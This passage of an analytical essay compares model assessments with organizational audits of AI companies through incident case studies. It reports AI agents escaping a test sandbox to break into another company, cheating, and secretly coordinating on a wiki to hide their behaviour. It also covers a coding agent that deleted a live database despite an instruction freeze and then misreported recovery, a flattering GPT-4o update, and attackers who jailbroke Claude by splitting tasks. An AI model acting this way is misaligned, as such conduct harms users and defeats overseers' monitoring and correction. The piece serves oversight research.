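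After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure in this situation. The model's tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. If the internal version misbehaved in 10 percent of attempts, an outsider testing the ChatGPT version could expect to see misbehavior in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

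Training records would have helped too. OpenAI's later analysis of a training run found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication increased during the run. The training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. An assessor who saw those records in June would have had good reason to ask what the finished model might do with a task it could not solve.

More testing would have carried its own risks, since the break-in happened during a model assessment. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, said that this kind of test had been normal for years and that the models had become more capable. OpenAI has also disclosed separate incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during tests by outside evaluators. In one of them, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned internet access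 on. An outside laboratory that runs a dangerous model is in effect a deployer during the test, so somebody should check its arrangements too.

### Would an audit of OpenAI have helped?

OpenAI already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 reports, although their public scope did not clearly include internal tests. A conventional audit that covered those tests might still have found little wrong, because the company had a security team, monitoring tools, on-call staff and an incident response plan.

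OpenAI had software that read models' reasoning during many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not during the hacking tests. A more thorough auditor could have found this gap without knowing anything about the coming attack, by comparing a list of current training runs and tests with a list of what the monitors covered. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate benefits from hindsight because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve the software.

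An auditor with technical experience might also have asked whether the monitors judged each action separately or followed an agent's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI said in July that it had added monitors that follow the whole sequence. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard.

But better monitoring might not have been enough, because an alert went off on June 27 and staff looked into it. An auditor could have tested how staff respond to an alert by sending those on call a realistic false alarm about an agent acting outside its permissions, then seeing whether they stopped the run and whom they told. An interview might also have worked, because members of the team that saw the message board in May could have described it if asked in June what odd behavior they had noticed lately.

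An auditor would have had to visit at the right time to catch that. About 46 days passed between the first signs in late May and the break-in. A yearly visit on a random date would have had a 13 percent chance of falling in that period, and a quarterly visit about a 50 percent chance. The gap in the monitors' coverage may well have existed before then, so an earlier visit could have found it.

OpenAI has since begun requiring monitoring of models' reasoning in all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

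The 30-minute rule might have changed the outcome in June, because staff had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real. But it would have applied only if they had rated the alert as severe, and they evidently did not think it was. To check whether the new rule works, an auditor should therefore look at alerts that staff rated as minor, as well as how quickly they paused the serious ones.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and to whom

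The Hugging Face case had a precedent. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's agents had used a mostly dormant German programming wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating and hiding their behavior, making more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

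No test of a model would reveal that a company was keeping an incident quiet. An auditor could find out by comparing the company's internal incident log with what it had told regulators, customers and outside evaluators, but the company might not have broken the law. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, argues that the Hugging Face incident would not have had to be reported under the laws of California, Illinois or New York. If so, an Illinois auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had filed its reports on time would have found no violation.

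Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but their agreement covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration during about a week in July. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, which are the main subjects of an organizational assessment. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, so they had much better evidence than usual for their findings about the agents.

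*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, usually in the company's offices. The evaluators would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Their assessment would be ongoing, and they would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. This would combine the two kinds of assessment, because the same people could test a model and find out what happened to the last alert about it.

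Some evidence from before the break-in suggests that this can work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The exercise did not provide complete protection, since Axios reports that Anthropic later said its models, too, had hacked real systems during tests. It is unclear whether METR's pilot covered the relevant monitoring, or whether those incidents came before or after it.

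Embedded evaluators also take up staff time and see trade secrets, and Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, vetting them and limiting what they can take off the premises. But too much supervision could make it harder for them to find what a company would rather hide.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

In the Hugging Face case, staff saw warning signs but did not understand them. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers raised a doubt about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI had retrained the model and also ran ChatGPT, so it was both developer and deployer.

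The update reached users on April 24 and 25 and made the model flatter them. The model praised silly business ideas and encouraged people in risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. A few days later, the company published an account saying that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process included no test for flattery, and the company gave more weight to the positive results.

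A model assessment would very likely have caught this failure if it had tested whether the model agrees with users just to please them. Researchers had already published ways to measure this, so the failure was fairly easy to foresee. The informal assessment did catch it, in a sense, but the testers had no measurement to cite.

An organizational assessment might or might not have caught the problem. OpenAI had followed a process that included tests, a trial and human reviewers, and an auditor could have approved the company for that reason. It would have been better to ask when a tester's doubts had last delayed a launch. If nobody could name a case, the auditor might have concluded that the testers had little influence. OpenAI later said it would let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and it added tests for flattery.

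The company had also expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. If the company had promised outside testing only for major releases, this update might not have qualified.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI had both developed Grok and deployed it to post publicly without human approval. The company blamed a change made late the previous evening to the software and instructions around the model, not the underlying model. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. xAI said the change was active for 16 hours.

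This is a clear case of configuration drift. A flawless test of Grok on July 6 would have been out of date on July 8. A test of the new instructions would probably have revealed the problem quickly, since ordinary users found it in less than a day. The testers could have given the altered system a few hundred hostile posts and read its replies. xAI's explanation doesn't entirely rule out a fault in the model, though, because another model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions.

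An auditor would have had an unusually good clue from an incident in May, when Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorization and bypassed the usual review. The company promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

In June, an auditor could have asked for the approval and test results for every change to the instructions since xAI promised to review them. Missing records would have shown that xAI had not kept its promise, and complete records that included no tests with hostile users would have shown that the review was too weak. Either finding could have helped only if the company had acted on it before July 7. Once the change was live, only monitoring could have shortened the 16 hours.

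### A coding agent with access to live data

Replit sells an AI agent that builds applications for people who may not know how to program. It built the agent on other companies' models, which made Replit a downstream deployer, like Eastmoor Bank. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he was able to restore it.

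Testing the model could have shown that such mistakes happen, but not that Replit's customers were exposed to them. OpenAI now runs a test of this kind, in which a model must complete a task without overwriting a user's work. OpenAI reports that on difficult cases designed to cause mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding them, slightly below the previous model's 0.88. These scores are not accident rates in normal use. But a developer's best model could still fail such a test a year after Lemkin lost his data, so it would be unwise to rely on an agent's good behavior to protect a live database.

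A check of the system around the model would have been more useful. Someone checking what damage the agent's permissions allowed could have found that it was able to delete live data during a freeze. Replit's remedies also suggest that the problem was in that surrounding system. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was separating customers' test databases from their live ones and adding a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

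Security auditors know this control well, because companies have long kept human programmers' experiments away from live data. Whether a SOC 2 audit would have found the problem depends on its scope. The auditor might have confirmed that Replit protected its own live systems this way without checking what the agent could do to a customer's live systems.

### Spies with customer accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using its coding agent, Claude Code. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers had claimed to be security testers and split the attack into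 small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic both developed and operated the service, and the attackers were its customers. This is one of the few cases where a company's check worked, though too late for the first victims. The account comes mainly from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had too little technical detail for them to verify it.

A model assessment could have shown that Claude was capable enough to help hackers and that a false story could get past its refusals. Testing only single harmful requests would probably have understated the risk, since these attackers avoided making them. Testers would have needed to imitate a whole campaign, preferably with several accounts.

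An organizational assessment could have examined whether Anthropic looked for patterns across conversations and how quickly it banned accounts. It could also have included a harmless attack on practice networks, run from ordinary customer accounts without warning the staff who monitor those accounts. The time Anthropic took to notice would measure its monitoring better than any policy document. If Anthropic had released the model for download, it would have had no accounts to monitor.

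### Where each check helps

The table extends these inferences to the main kinds of failure, assuming that the assessors are competent and that the organizational assessment covers whichever company runs the system, including its internal use.

| Failure | What a model assessment can reveal | What an organizational assessment can reveal | What both can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | What the model can do with good tools and enough time | Whether the company tests models before its own staff use them | An ability that nobody thought to test |
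| Hidden misalignment | Deception or cheating during tests | What the training rewarded, and which activities the monitors cover | A model that recognizes tests and also evades the monitors |
| Changed configuration | Faults in the new version, if someone repeats the tests | Who can make changes, and whether they must test them first | A change that staff consider too small to review |
| Unsafe internal use | How the unreleased model behaves with the staff's tools | Agents' permissions, logs and past alerts | A side project missing from the lists that both assessors received |
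| Theft of weights | How much harm a thief could do with an unfiltered copy | Access controls, staff vetting and the results of practice attacks | A trusted employee who turns spy, or an unknown software flaw |
| Poor human oversight | Which mistakes are hard for people to spot | Whether reviewers have time and authority, and how many planted errors they catch | Reviewers who are careful only while someone is watching |
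| Misuse | Whether the model helps attackers and how well the filters work | Whether staff detect abuse and close accounts quickly | An attack spread over several companies' models, or one using downloaded weights |
| Slow incident response | Very little | How staff handled past alerts and perform in drills | An emergency unlike any that staff have practiced for |

Theft of weights (the trained network itself) and slow incident response are mostly matters for an organizational assessment. The model assessment matters more for dangerous capability, because an auditor who finds that Larkfield runs excellent tests still needs to know the results. The quality of human oversight depends heavily on the deployer. Larkfield can measure how often its model makes plausible mistakes, but somebody has to watch Eastmoor's loan officers to see whether they catch them. Hospitals that relied on Epic's own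 figures for its sepsis model had a similar gap in their evidence.

Several entries in the organizational column, such as practice attacks, planted errors and surprise drills, go well beyond what an ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 auditor normally does. An organizational assessment limited to reading documents and interviewing managers would catch far less than the table suggests.

### How many failures would two checks miss?

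Suppose a model assessment would catch 60 of 100 failures and an organizational assessment would catch 50. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Even with both figures, we could not work out how many failures would get past both checks.

One check catches 60 of the 100 failures and the other catches 50, so both must catch at least 10 of the same failures. The number that both miss is the number that both catch minus 10.

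| How the two checks relate | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organizational assessment catches everything the model assessment misses | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| The two are independent | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| The organizational assessment catches only what the model assessment also catches | 50 | 60 | 40 |

If the checks are independent, the organizational assessment catches half of the 40 failures that the model assessment misses, which leaves 20. In the last row, the company pays for two assessments and gets no more protection than from the model assessment alone.

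The two checks examine different things, but they can miss the same failures because the same company often decides what both cover. Suppose 25 of the 100 failures occur in internal use, which Larkfield has excluded from both. The model assessment catches 60 of the other 75, and the organizational assessment catches 50. If the two are independent within that group, only 5 of the 75 escape both. Adding the 25 from internal use gives 30 missed failures, compared with 20 if the assessments were independent across all 100.

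If Larkfield spent more on its model tests and they caught 70 of the 75 failures instead of 60, the total missed would fall from 30 to about 27. If it instead let an assessor examine internal use, and that assessor caught 15 of the 25 failures there, the total would fall to 15. With these numbers, a mediocre check of internal use, which nobody has examined, would reduce the number of missed failures more than an excellent check of the model, which two assessors have already examined.

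All of this assumes the company acts on what the checks find. OpenAI's staff caught the problem in late May and again on June 27, and the break-in still happened. If the two checks found 80 failures and Larkfield fixed three-quarters of them, 40 of the original 100 would still occur.

Better figures would require a shared record of failures. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyze the training data.

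Researchers could use those records to estimate how much the two checks overlap. They would give one group what a model assessor could have known before each incident, and another group what an auditor of the company could have known. Both sets would also include records from periods when nothing went wrong, and neither group would know which were which. The incidents that neither group flagged would give a rough count of the failures that both checks miss.
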